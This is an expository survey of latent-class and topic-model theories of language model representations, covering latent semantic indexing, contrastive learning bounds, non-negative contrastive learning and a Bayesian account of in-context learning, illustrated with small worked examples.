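# Latent-class and topic-model theories of what language models represent

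## Hidden variables in text and what it means to recover them

A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each word from the words before it. Its developers do not label the training documents by subject, language or style, but researchers can still read such properties from the vectors of numbers the model computes to make its predictions, often with very simple tools. Latent-class and topic-model theories explain this by treating the properties as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help generate a text. For example, a writer's choice to write about football makes some words likely and others rare. On this account, a model has to compute something about the subject to predict the words well.

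Latent variables are much older than language models, and statisticians have long fitted them to medical diagnoses, biological taxonomies and collections of documents. The statistician decides in advance what kind of hidden variable there is and how it produces the data. Language model developers don't specify either, so we need an argument for why we should expect to find such variables inside a language model.

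### Next-token prediction

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, called the context x, the model assigns each token y in its vocabulary a probability p(y|x) of coming next. Training adjusts the model to raise the log-probability of the tokens that came next, summed over a very large body of text. Most of the theory assumes that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training makes the model's probabilities match the true ones.

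The last step of the calculation has a fixed form, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed to cover GPT-2, GPT-3 and many other networks:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over every token y′.

Here f(x) is the representation, the vector that the network computes from the context. The output vector g(y) has the same length and comes from a lookup table with one entry per token. The dot product f(x)·g(y) gives each token a score. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total, an operation called the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The total cancels when one compares two tokens:

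log [p(y|x) / p(y′|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′)).

Log-ratios of probabilities are therefore linear in the representation, and most of the theorems about what f(x) must contain start from this line.

The form describes only the final layer of the network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that theorems built on this form do not carry over to earlier layers, although experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

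### Three ways to generate a text

A generative model is a recipe for producing data by chance. The simplest one with a hidden variable is the latent class model. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, define it through an unobserved class Z with r possible values, where class i has probability π_i. Once Z is given, the observed variables are independent of one another. For text, the observed variables are the words. The recipe picks one class for the whole text and then draws every word separately from the distribution belonging to that class:

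p(w₁, …, w_N) = Σ_c p(c) p(w₁|c) ⋯ p(w_N|c).

The words are independent only within a class. Across a whole collection they are correlated, because "goal" is evidence that a text is about football and so raises the chance of "team". In this model, the class accounts for all the correlation between words.

Single-class membership is a strong assumption. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, call the latent class model for text a "mixture of unigrams", and they found it often too limited for a large collection, since a document on the economics of football has to fall under one heading or the other. Their own model, latent Dirichlet allocation or LDA, lets a document draw on several topics, where a topic is a probability distribution over words. It generates each document as follows:

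1. Draw the number of words N. (A Poisson distribution serves, but nothing depends on that choice.)
2. Draw a vector θ of topic proportions, such as 70% football and 30% economics, from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. The Dirichlet is a standard distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one.
3. For each of the N positions, draw a topic z according to the proportions θ, and then draw a word from that topic's distribution.

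The probability of a document averages over everything hidden, with an integral over the proportions and, inside it, a sum over topics at each word:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∫ p(θ|α) ∏ₙ [Σ_z p(z|θ) p(wₙ|z)] dθ.

LDA differs from the latent class model in drawing a topic for each word rather than once per document. With k topics, LDA has one more parameter, because α has k entries while k class probabilities that sum to one have only k − 1 free values. A larger α tends to spread each document more evenly over the topics.

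Both recipes give a text the same probability whatever order its words are in. Probabilists call such sequences exchangeable, and Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if a hidden parameter were first drawn at random and the items were then drawn independently given that parameter. This theorem gives topic models a principled basis, but only for the aspects of text in which word order hardly matters. Subject matter may be one such aspect, but grammar is not.

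A hidden Markov model accounts for word order by letting the hidden state change from word to word. The next state depends only on the current one, through a table of transition probabilities, and each word depends only on the state at its own position. If the state never changes, the model becomes the latent class model with one word distribution per class. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses a generalized version in which the hidden state is a vector and each token acts on it as a matrix. Any distribution over sequences can be described this way, so the generalized model makes assumptions about language only when one specifies how large the hidden state is or whether it divides into parts.

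A text may also depend on several latent variables at once. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a discrete latent variable whose values are distinct attributes that a person can interpret, such as past and present for tense. Shai and colleagues study processes in which several factors, each with its own hidden state, run in parallel and jointly generate a single stream of tokens.

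### The posterior, with an example

Generation runs from the hidden variable to the words. A reader, or a program that predicts the next word, has to go the other way. The posterior is the probability of each value of the latent variable given the text seen so far, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

p(c|x) = p(c) p(x|c) / Σ p(c′) p(x|c′), with the sum over all classes c′.

Take a language of four words and two classes, football and cooking, which are equally likely before any word appears.

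| Word | Probability under football | Probability under cooking |
|---|---|---|
| goal | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| team | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| salt | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| oven | 0.05 | 0.4 |

The text "goal team" has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 under football and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 under cooking, so the posterior probability of football is 0.2 / 0.2025, or 98.8%. "Goal" is ten times as likely under football as under cooking, and "team" is eight times as likely, so the odds are eighty to one for football. Each further word multiplies the odds and so adds a term to their logarithm, which is one reason log-probabilities appear so often in these theories.

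The posterior is also what the best possible prediction uses. To predict the next word, one averages the two columns of the table, weighted by the posterior:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x).

After "goal team", this gives 49.4% for "goal", 39.6% for "team", 5.6% for "salt" and 5.4% for "oven". In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) apply the same identity to topic mixtures, replacing the sum with an integral over the proportions θ. They use it to argue that learning to predict exchangeable text amounts to implicit Bayesian inference about its topics.

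We can also solve the average for the posterior, which gives the probability of football as (p(goal|x) − 0.05) / 0.45. Anyone who has the correct next-word probabilities in this small language therefore also has the posterior, even if they have never heard of football. This is the strongest reason to expect traces of latent variables in a good predictor. The argument requires that we know the table and that the two classes give different next-word probabilities.

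The text "goal salt" shows that the hidden variable a posterior describes depends on the generative model one assumes. Under the latent class model, the text has probability 0.025 in either class, so the posterior stays at fifty-fifty. LDA, with these two topics and a uniform prior over mixing proportions, gives the text a probability of about 0.059, more than twice as high, because each word can come from a different topic. A hidden Markov model whose state stays the same from one word to the next with probability 0.9 gives a 68% probability that the state at the second word is cooking, because the text may have changed subject. For "salt goal", it gives a 68% probability that the second state is football.

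### Three separate questions

Talk of a model "recovering the hidden variables" of text runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether a text determines its latent variables is a question about language and statistics, and it would arise even if neural networks did not exist. As "goal salt" shows, a short text can leave its class undecided even when the word table is known. A deeper problem is that the texts may not determine the table itself. Suppose every text in the four-word language were one word long. The two classes above would then produce "goal" and "salt" 27.5% of the time each, and "team" and "oven" 22.5% each. A different pair of classes would produce the same frequencies, one using only "goal" and "team" in the ratio 55 to 45, the other only "salt" and "oven" in the same ratio. A single class with no hidden variable would produce them too, so no number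 of one-word texts could distinguish these three possibilities.

A parameter is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as swapping the names of the classes. As Allman and colleagues stress, this definition assumes exact knowledge of the observed distribution, so it sets aside sampling error. A model is generically identifiable if this uniqueness holds for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, roughly a set so thin that a randomly chosen value has no chance of landing in it. Parameter values that give two classes identical word distributions are among these exceptions, because shifting probability from one class to the other doesn't change any text's probability. Determining which models of text meet these standards, and how many words per text they need, requires theorems.

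Even perfectly identifiable classes would not settle whether the training objective determines the representation f(x). Training rewards correct probabilities, and the softmax form computes those from dot products alone, so f(x) and g(y) can change together in some ways without changing any prediction. Identifiability can be defined for representations too. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, call a model identifiable up to an equivalence if any two versions of it that yield the same distribution are equivalent in that sense, for example equal up to an invertible linear map. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes "statistical" identifiability, where the model and its data determine the representation, from "structural" identifiability, where the factors behind the data can be recovered. The first does not guarantee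 the second, so two networks' representations can match perfectly and still encode nothing that corresponds to a topic.

It takes experiments to find out whether a trained model encodes the latent variables, because real models are trained imperfectly, on finite data, and on text that no simple process generated. Most of these experiments use two tools.

A linear probe is a linear predictor that researchers train to read a property from a model's representations, using examples where the property is already known. Lee and colleagues count a property as linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b exist for which W·(representation) + b predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance, for a given model, layer and set of texts. All of these details matter, and so does the exact wording of the property. According to the survey, for example, probes of a network trained on records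 of the board game Othello told black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when telling the current player's stones from the opponent's.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model's later computation uses it. Lee and colleagues treat use as a separate claim, which requires intervening on the representation and watching the output change. A successful probe also doesn't show that the property occupies much of the representation, as the four-word language illustrates. Let f(x) be the list of the log-probabilities of "goal", "team", "salt" and "oven", and let g(y) be the vector that picks out the entry for y. This satisfies the softmax form exactly. The entry for "goal" exceeds the entry for "salt" exactly when football is the more probable class, so a linear probe that subtracts one from the other always picks the likelier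 class, even though this predictor contains only word probabilities.

A linear probe can recover latent variables even from an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated data with two known latent variables and fed them through networks with random weights. Once such a network had about a hundred units, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly. They then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the network's features the two variables could explain. The share levelled off at about 20% for random networks, compared with 99% for a wide network trained to output the variables with a penalty on large weights. Their work concerns simulations and vision models, so the figures do not transfer to language models, but the warning about relying on linear probes still applies.

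A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, write the usual version as two steps. An encoder computes a code z from the representation and keeps only its k largest entries, and a decoder then rebuilds the representation as Dz + b, where the columns of the matrix D are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction and often find a recognisable theme, which they may take for a latent variable that the model has encoded. But two training runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries, in which case they cannot both have found the true variables of the text. Nelson and colleagues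 also prove that even a fixed dictionary can allow different codes for the same input with equally small error.

### Four positions

In the simplest theory, each text belongs to one latent class, and the representation encodes the probability of each class given the words so far. In theories that follow LDA, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, a text can mix topics, and the representation should encode the posterior over the mixture. In a third group of theories, several hidden variables act at once. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose that these variables are discrete concepts, while Shai and colleagues propose factors that evolve separately. The opposing view, which draws on results like that of Roeder and colleagues, is that prediction determines a representation only up to changes that leave every probability the same, so it does not identify any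 hidden variables as the real ones.

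## One class per text, with little overlap between classes

If every text has exactly one latent class and the classes share few words, two football texts will tend to share words, while a football text and a cooking text will share almost none. Even a crude method should then be able to sort texts by class. Papadimitriou, Raghavan and colleagues (1998), in *Latent Semantic Indexing*, proved a theorem to this effect for a method that uses only word counts. Later work extended the idea to neural networks. In both cases, the proofs show where each assumption is needed.

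### Latent semantic indexing

*Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) introduced latent semantic indexing (LSI) to improve document search. A search for the exact word "car" misses documents that say "automobile", and a search for "surfing" returns documents about both ocean surfing and web surfing. LSI compares documents by which words tend to occur together across the whole collection. Deerwester and colleagues used "semantic structure" to mean only these correlations.

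The method starts from a matrix A with one row per word and one column per document, whose entries count how often each word occurs in each document. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as

A = U D Vᵀ.

The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of words. D is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, which measure how much of A lies along each direction, and V gives the documents' positions along those directions. LSI keeps the k directions with the largest singular values and discards the rest, so each document becomes a list of k numbers. No matrix of rank k is closer to A in total squared error than the one LSI produces. Papadimitriou and colleagues pointed out that this well-known fact explains only why the compression does little harm, not why search results improved.

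Their explanation begins with a generative model. They call a collection pure if each document involves a single topic. They call it ε-separable if each topic has a set of primary words, no two sets overlap, and the words in each set have a total probability of at least 1 − ε under their topic. In the football and cooking example, "goal" and "team" have a combined probability of 0.9 under football, and "salt" and "oven" have 0.9 under cooking, so ε is 0.1.

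The theorem applies to pure, ε-separable collections with k topics in which no word makes up much of its topic. If LSI keeps k directions, the cosine between two documents is at least 1 − δ when they share a topic and at most δ when they don't, where δ is of the order of ε. The probability that this holds for all pairs at once approaches one as the collection grows.

The proof is easiest to follow when ε is zero, so that football documents contain only football words. If we sort the documents by topic and the words by primary set, A has blocks down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The documents in a block share their topic's word frequencies but differ by chance in the words they contain. The shared pattern adds up across documents, while the chance differences scatter over many directions. Each block's largest singular value is therefore much larger than its second largest, and the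 k largest singular values of A are the largest from each of the k blocks. LSI keeps the directions that correspond to these k values. Football documents have no component along the cooking direction, so they all lie on the football axis.

When ε is small but not zero, stray words add a small matrix to the blocks. A standard result on perturbed matrices shows that this tilts the k-dimensional space only slightly if the gap between the kth singular value and the next is wide. In a later version of the paper, Papadimitriou and colleagues prove the exact and perturbed cases separately. They also require long documents, because the word counts of a short document can differ greatly from its topic's probabilities. The 1998 theorem lacks this condition.

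They also tested the prediction on 1,000 artificial documents of 50 to 100 words, generated from 20 topics with a vocabulary of 2,000 words. Each topic spread 95% of its probability equally over 100 primary words and the remaining 5% over the whole vocabulary. LSI with 20 directions reduced the average angle between documents on the same topic from 62 degrees to 1 degree, while the average angle between documents on different topics went from 90 degrees to 89. Documents on different topics already had hardly any words in common, so the gain came almost entirely from pulling together documents that used different words from the same topic's list. A few pairs still went wrong, with the closest two documents on different topics 6 degrees apart and the farthest two on the same topic 18 degrees apart.

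The data satisfied the theorem's assumptions by construction, and the experimenters knew the number of topics. Real collections fit these conditions less well. *Iterative Residual Rescaling* (Ando and Lee, 2001) related the performance of LSI to how evenly the documents are distributed over topics. A topic's singular value grows with the number of documents about it, so a minor variation within a common topic can displace a rare topic from the k directions that LSI keeps.

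Papadimitriou and colleagues thought purity was probably too strong an assumption. They considered a small ε more realistic, since search engines usually delete common words such as "the" before building the matrix. But a language model also has to predict those words, which every topic uses. Papadimitriou (2019) still described the assumptions as strong in *Latent semantic indexing twenty years later*.

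### Pairs of texts from the same class

Unlike LSI, which can only rotate and compress word counts, a neural network can compute almost any function of a text, including ones that depend on word order, so a theory of its representations can't rely on the singular value decomposition. *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an alternative theory for networks trained by contrastive learning, where the network is shown pairs of similar texts and learns to give them similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones.

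In their model, nature first picks a latent class c with probability ρ(c) and then draws two texts, x and x⁺, independently from that class. These form a positive pair. A third text x⁻, the negative, comes from the collection at large. The training loss is

L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)))],

where f(x) is the vector for text x and ℓ penalises low values. One choice is the hinge loss, ℓ(v) = max(0, 1 − v), which is zero once the positive scores at least one point more than the negative. No one tells the network which class a text came from. The words within a text need not be independent either, which makes the model more general than the one behind LSI.

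Arora and colleagues judge the result by how well a simple classifier can use it. Pick two different classes at random, average the vectors of each class, and assign a new text to the class whose average has the larger dot product with the text's vector. Let τ be the probability that two independent draws from ρ give the same class. Then the average loss of this classifier satisfies

classification loss ≤ (L(f) − τ) / (1 − τ).

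The proof first replaces x⁺ and x⁻ with the averages of their classes, which cannot raise the loss because ℓ is convex. If the two classes differ, the remaining loss is the classification loss. If they are the same, the averages cancel and the loss is ℓ(0) = 1. Weighting these cases by 1 − τ and τ and rearranging gives the bound. For example, suppose football and cooking texts are equally likely, and a network maps every football text to 1 and every cooking text to −1. When the negative comes from the other class, the score difference is 2 and the loss is zero. When it comes from the same class, the loss is 1. L(f) and τ are therefore both 0.5, and the bound correctly gives a classification loss of zero.

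The second case is what Arora and colleagues call class collision. A supposed negative that shares the class of x pushes apart two texts that belong together. Its cost is at least 1 however good the network is, and it grows with the spread of each class's vectors. Separating the two cases leads to a second bound:

classification loss ≤ L≠(f) + β·s(f).

Here L≠ is the training loss when the classes differ, s measures the spread within classes, and β is proportional to τ/(1 − τ). Both bounds also have a term for sampling error, which vanishes with enough data. With many equally common classes, collisions are rare and β is small. If the network compares each text with several negatives, β rises with their number, so adding negatives can eventually do harm.

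The dependence on spread reflects a weakness of the training method. Arora and colleagues construct a case in which one available function separates two classes perfectly but also spreads each class widely along an irrelevant direction. That direction also affects the dot products, so the function has a high training loss. A function that maps every text to zero has a lower loss, so training selects it even though it is useless.

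The main test on text used 3,029 Wikipedia articles as the classes, with 200 sentences from each. A network trained only on groups of sentences from the same article, without article labels, could tell two random articles apart with 97.7% accuracy using class averages, the same as a network trained with labels. With ten articles to choose from, the network trained without labels reached 87.4% and the supervised one 87.2%. With all 3,029 articles and averages computed from five labelled sentences per article, they reached 17.0% and 21.7% respectively.

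The positive pairs came from known classes, so these results show that the method works when its central assumption is true. The experimenters also trained on 560,000 sentences from film reviews and classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Averaging over blocks of ten similar sentences, which tightens the convexity step in the proof, gave 89.7% accuracy. An earlier method that used the same blocks as separate pairs reached 86.7%.

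In practice, a positive pair is often two altered copies of one item, such as two crops of a photograph. These copies resemble each other far more than two independent draws from a class would. Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, avoid the independence assumption. They compare an ordinary contrastive loss with one that uses labels to remove same-class items from the negatives. For C classes of equal size, the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), whatever the network or the data. This bound is 2.13 for two classes and 0.07 for a hundred.

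The bound limits the harm from class collision, but it can't explain why networks find meaningful classes, because it holds for every way of sorting the items into C equal groups, including random ones. If the groups are meaningful ones, such as football and cooking, the reason must lie in the data or the network.

Luthra and colleagues' experiments on images also qualify the idea that members of a class gather together. Training without labels reduced the overall spread within classes only modestly, but it reduced the spread along the line joining two class centres, which is the direction a linear probe uses, by about a factor of ten. With 100 labelled examples per class, probes reached 61.7% accuracy on a standard set of 100 image classes, compared with 73.7% for a network trained with the label-aware loss. A follow-up, *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive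 Learning* (2025), finds that the representations from the two kinds of training agree more closely as the number of classes grows.

### One coordinate per class

Even if the classes form clean clusters, individual entries of f(x) may not correspond to classes. The contrastive losses above depend only on dot products, which stay the same when every vector is rotated in the same way. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) rules out most of these rotations by forbidding negative entries. If football texts sit at (1, 0) and cooking texts at (0, 1), rotating the plane makes some entry negative, though swapping the axes does not.

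They analyse a version of the loss with squares in place of the hinge:

−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

Its minimum is reached when f(x)·f(x′) equals P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′)), the factor by which two texts turn up as a positive pair more often than chance would pair them. If positive pairs are independent draws from one class, Bayes' rule gives

P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′)) = Σ_c P(c|x) P(c|x′) / P(c).

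The right-hand side is itself a dot product, so the vector whose entry for class c is P(c|x)/√P(c) achieves the minimum. This optimal representation is the class posterior with each entry rescaled, and none of its entries is negative. This part of the theorem holds however much the classes overlap. When they overlap little, most texts have one probable class, so the vectors are sparse, with most entries near zero.

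Wang and colleagues need each class to have at least one text that could not have come from any other class, so that this is the only solution apart from reordering the entries. Such a text lies on its class's axis, which rules out any rotation. Anchor words play a similar role in topic models.

Wang and colleagues also used images in their experiments. About 90% of the entries were zero for a typical image, whereas ordinary contrastive training produced almost no zeros. When they drew the positive pairs from ten known classes, the activity concentrated in about ten coordinates, as the theorem predicts. The uniqueness condition held less well in training without labels, where even the sparsest images activated two coordinates. They regard the condition as approximately true.

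Later results suggest that the one-class assumption is the main obstacle. Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, consider photographs of birds and planes against a blue sky. Training makes the representations of two views of one bird similar and those of a bird and a plane different, so it pushes a "sky" coordinate both up and down. They scored each coordinate by how consistently the images that activate it belong to one class. On 100 classes of photographs, ordinary contrastive learning scored 1%, which is chance, and the non-negative method scored 14.9%. Adding a gate that learns to switch off shared features raised this to 36.1%. The gate improves the match with classes by discarding the sky, which is a drawback if the aim is to recover everything that helped generate the image.

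*Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies the non-negativity constraint to a model trained on images and their captions, and reports that the constraint alone does not produce a satisfactory dictionary of features. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) cites the uniqueness theorem to support a method for sparse embeddings, but the method's loss uses each item as its own positive partner. Under the theory, each item is then its own class, so the theorem gives no reason to expect classes that many items share.

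### From pairs to next words

A language model isn't trained on positive pairs of this kind, but next-word prediction has a similar structure. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary classification training is a form of contrastive learning in which the item and its label make up the positive pair. For a language model, the item is the context and the label is the next word. If words are independent given the class, the context and the next word are two independent draws from the same class, as Arora and colleagues assume.

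The four-word language shows how strongly this favours clusters. In a football text, each word multiplies the odds of football against cooking by about 5.8 on average (a geometric mean). After five words, the odds are typically about 6,800 to one, which puts the correct next-word probabilities within a hundredth of a percentage point of those in the football column. A single "salt" or "oven" among the five words widens the gap to about a tenth of a point at most, although three or more make cooking more likely than football. Because the softmax form links differences in f(x) to differences in these probabilities, all typical football contexts must have nearly the same representation in every direction that affects the prediction.

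This is probably the best argument for the simplest theory, but it also shows how the theory falls short for real text. The argument depends on the assumption that earlier words don't help predict the next one once the class is known. In English, "the" and "the team has" need different continuations even in the same football report. A model that predicts both correctly can't give them the same representation, so the class can account for at most part of f(x). The loss matters too. With the squared loss, the dot products match ratios of probabilities, while with the softmax they match log probabilities, up to a constant for each context. The result that each coordinate is a rescaled posterior therefore does not carry over to the softmax unchanged.

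### Adding hockey

A third class, hockey, might use the same words as football in slightly different proportions: "goal" 0.4, "team" 0.5, "salt" 0.05 and "oven" 0.05. If the three classes are equally likely, "goal team" has a posterior of 49.7% for football, 49.7% for hockey and 0.6% for cooking. The text still has exactly one class, but we can't tell from its words whether that class is football or hockey.

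Separability fails because football and hockey can't both have "goal" and "team" as primary words, since primary sets may not overlap. The best available division gives "goal" to football and "team" to hockey, which raises ε from 0.1 to 0.5. The theorem on LSI then guarantees nothing useful, because football and hockey documents are nearly parallel despite their different topics. Their average word-count vectors are only 13 degrees apart, compared with 77 degrees for football and cooking.

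The two sports differ only in the balance between "goal" and "team", and LSI tends to remove this kind of difference. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that when two words appear alongside the same other words, as "car" and "automobile" do, the direction that contrasts them has a very small singular value, so LSI drops it. That helps a search engine handle synonyms, but here it would erase the distinction between the two sports.

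The bound of Arora and colleagues holds however much the classes overlap, but it becomes much less informative when they overlap heavily. On two-word texts, the best possible classifier tells football from cooking 90.5% of the time and football from hockey only 55.5% of the time. The lowest achievable hinge loss, averaged over pairs of classes, rises from 0.19 to 0.42. No training method can do better, because the texts don't contain enough information to separate the classes more reliably.

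Non-negative contrastive learning no longer determines the axes once hockey is added to the language. Even in the original language, no two-word text is certain to be about football, but "goal goal" is 99% likely to be, and one can rotate the representation by only about half a degree before some entry turns negative. With hockey added, "goal goal" is 61% football and 39% hockey. One can then rotate the football and hockey coordinates by up to 33 degrees in either direction without producing a negative entry or changing the loss, so each coordinate could be a blend of the two sports.

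Longer texts make overlapping classes easier to tell apart. In a football text, each word provides about eighty times less evidence against hockey than against cooking, but after roughly a hundred words the typical odds favor football over hockey by ten to one. Overlap therefore increases the number of words needed to distinguish classes, but it makes them impossible to distinguish only when their word distributions are identical.

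### A text on two subjects

In the latent class model, more words should eventually identify a text's class. But if a text is half about football and half about cooking, more words add evidence for both classes, and the posterior swings between them. If the text is long, its average word-count vector is 39 degrees from each subject's, so it is neither nearly parallel nor nearly orthogonal to texts about either one.

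Mixed documents break the block structure that the proof for LSI relies on. A mixed document has words from the primary sets of two topics, so its column crosses two blocks, and its dot products with documents on both topics are positive even when ε is zero. The directions that LSI keeps may still span the right space, because a mixed document combines the topics' patterns, but documents no longer collect along k separate axes. Papadimitriou and colleagues include mixtures of topics in their general model but prove their theorem only for pure collections, and they leave the extension as an open question.

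Contrastive learning fails on mixed documents when its positive pairs don't share a class. If we split these documents into sentences and pair sentences from the same document, a sentence about goals may be paired with one about ovens. The convexity step in the proof of Arora and colleagues still works, but it now produces an average over whatever appears in the same documents, rather than the average of a class. A small training loss therefore no longer implies that football and cooking are easy to separate.

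The formula behind non-negative contrastive learning also fails when a text mixes classes. It has one term for each class, covering pairs in which both members came from that class. If documents mix two topics in uniformly random proportions, two words from the same document come from different topics a third of the time, and the formula has no terms for those pairs. Contrastive learning can still recover information about mixtures, but the proof has to start from a different model.

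Treating "football and cooking" as a class of its own would make every text pure again, but the classes would no longer be separable, because the new class shares all its words with the two old ones. In the four-word language, adding it raises ε from 0.1 to 0.55, which is worse than adding hockey. Wang and colleagues allow classes to be as fine as one likes, down to a single item each, but a hundred subjects already give 4,950 such pairs, before counting unequal shares.

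## One hidden concept per document, inferred from the prompt

A model that assigns each document to one class can also describe ordered text if the class controls which words follow which. For example, short entries about famous people might each give a name, a nationality and an occupation. Suppose biographies put the nationality first in 80% of entries, while directories put the occupation first in 80%. Both kinds of document use the same words equally often, so someone who knows the usual order can tell them apart, but a method based on word counts, such as latent semantic indexing, can't.

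Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a model of this kind to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt (the text a user gives it) without further training. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". GPT-3's developers did not train it specifically to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues propose that it learned to infer what kind of document a text comes from, and that it uses the examples in a prompt as evidence for the same inference.

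### The prediction as an average over classes

In Xie and colleagues' model, each training document starts with a random draw of θ from a prior p(θ). A hidden Markov model whose transition probabilities depend on θ then generates the whole document. They call θ a concept, but it is a latent class in the sense used so far, because each document has exactly one value of θ.

A prompt consists of n examples and a test input. Each example has k tokens, of which the last is the output, and a delimiter such as a line break follows it. All the examples come from one class, θ*. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly predicts the next token y by averaging over classes:

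p(y|prompt) = Σ_θ p(y|prompt, θ) p(θ|prompt).

This is the average from the football and cooking example, except that the prediction within a class now also depends on the preceding words. If the classes form a continuous family, an integral replaces the sum. Bayes' rule gives the weight of any class relative to the right one:

p(θ|prompt) / p(θ*|prompt) = [p(θ) / p(θ*)] · exp(n·r(θ)), where r(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt|θ) / p(prompt|θ*)].

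The quantity r(θ) is the average evidence per example for class θ over the correct class θ*. If r(θ) converges to a negative number for every wrong class, the weights of the wrong classes shrink exponentially as examples accumulate, leaving only the prediction under θ*.

Suppose a document is initially equally likely to be a biography or a directory. A nationality is four times as likely to come straight after a name in a biography as in a directory, so two examples of this pattern raise the odds of a biography to sixteen to one, a posterior probability of 94%. The probability that a nationality comes after "Marie Curie" rises from 50% to 76%.

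### Why a prompt differs from a document

That calculation left out the breaks between examples. A biography normally continues from "German" to an occupation, and rarely jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable under every class, including the right one. The breaks can also favour the wrong class. If directories contain more incomplete entries than biographies, each break is evidence for directories, and every new example adds another break.

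Since 20% of biography entries put the occupation first, an example drawn from biographies multiplies the odds in their favour by a geometric mean of about 2.3. If a break is twice as likely in a directory as in a biography, the odds still grow by 15% per example, and biographies eventually become the more probable source. If a break is three times as likely, the odds shrink by 23% per example, so adding examples makes the prediction worse. Longer examples would help, because a second equally informative word would raise the factor from 2.3 to 5.3.

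The distinguishability condition of Xie and colleagues requires the evidence inside an example to outweigh the distortion around it. For every class θ other than θ*,

Σ_j KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim, with the sum over the k tokens of an example.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL_j measures how much the jth token favours the prompt's true source over θ. It is the expected log-ratio of the token's probabilities under the two, given the earlier tokens of the example. The term ε_start allows for the unusual way examples begin, and ε_delim for the delimiters. In the biography example, the left side is log 2.3 (0.83), while the penalty for a break is log 2 (0.69) in the first case and log 3 (1.10) in the second.

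This condition replaces low overlap between classes. In the football and hockey example, overlap only meant that a reader needed more words. Here more examples may not help, because each one adds distortion as well as evidence. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the error terms are worst-case bounds.

The main theorem assumes that the condition holds, that θ* is among the training classes, and that the examples start roughly as text after a delimiter would. It also requires some regularity conditions, mainly to ensure that the prompt is possible under θ*. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable next token becomes the most probable one under the distribution that generated the prompt. No other predictor has a lower error rate. In the proof, the delimiters make the examples nearly independent, up to a bounded factor per example, and the error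 terms include these factors.

The theorem guarantees only the top choice, not the full set of probabilities. When some classes are too similar to distinguish, Xie and colleagues prove, under extra assumptions, that the excess error still falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. Classes that similar tend to predict similar outputs, so confusing them does little harm.

### The GINC experiments

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with about ten million tokens. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and a fixed table maps each pair to a token. The five classes differ only in how likely each property is to follow another. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9.

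They trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. They then tested the networks on prompts with up to 64 examples of 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. With 64 examples of ten tokens each, it reached the following levels:

| Network | 50-token vocabulary | 100-token vocabulary | 150-token vocabulary |
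|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary helps because fewer hidden states share a token, which makes the current state easier to infer. Xie and colleagues also note that, with a 50-token vocabulary, the 16-layer transformer did better on prompts than the 12-layer one, although their losses on held-out documents were equal. The error margins overlap, and the advantage disappears with a 150-token vocabulary. Still, models with equal loss can differ in how well they handle prompts, because texts like the prompts rarely occur in the training data.

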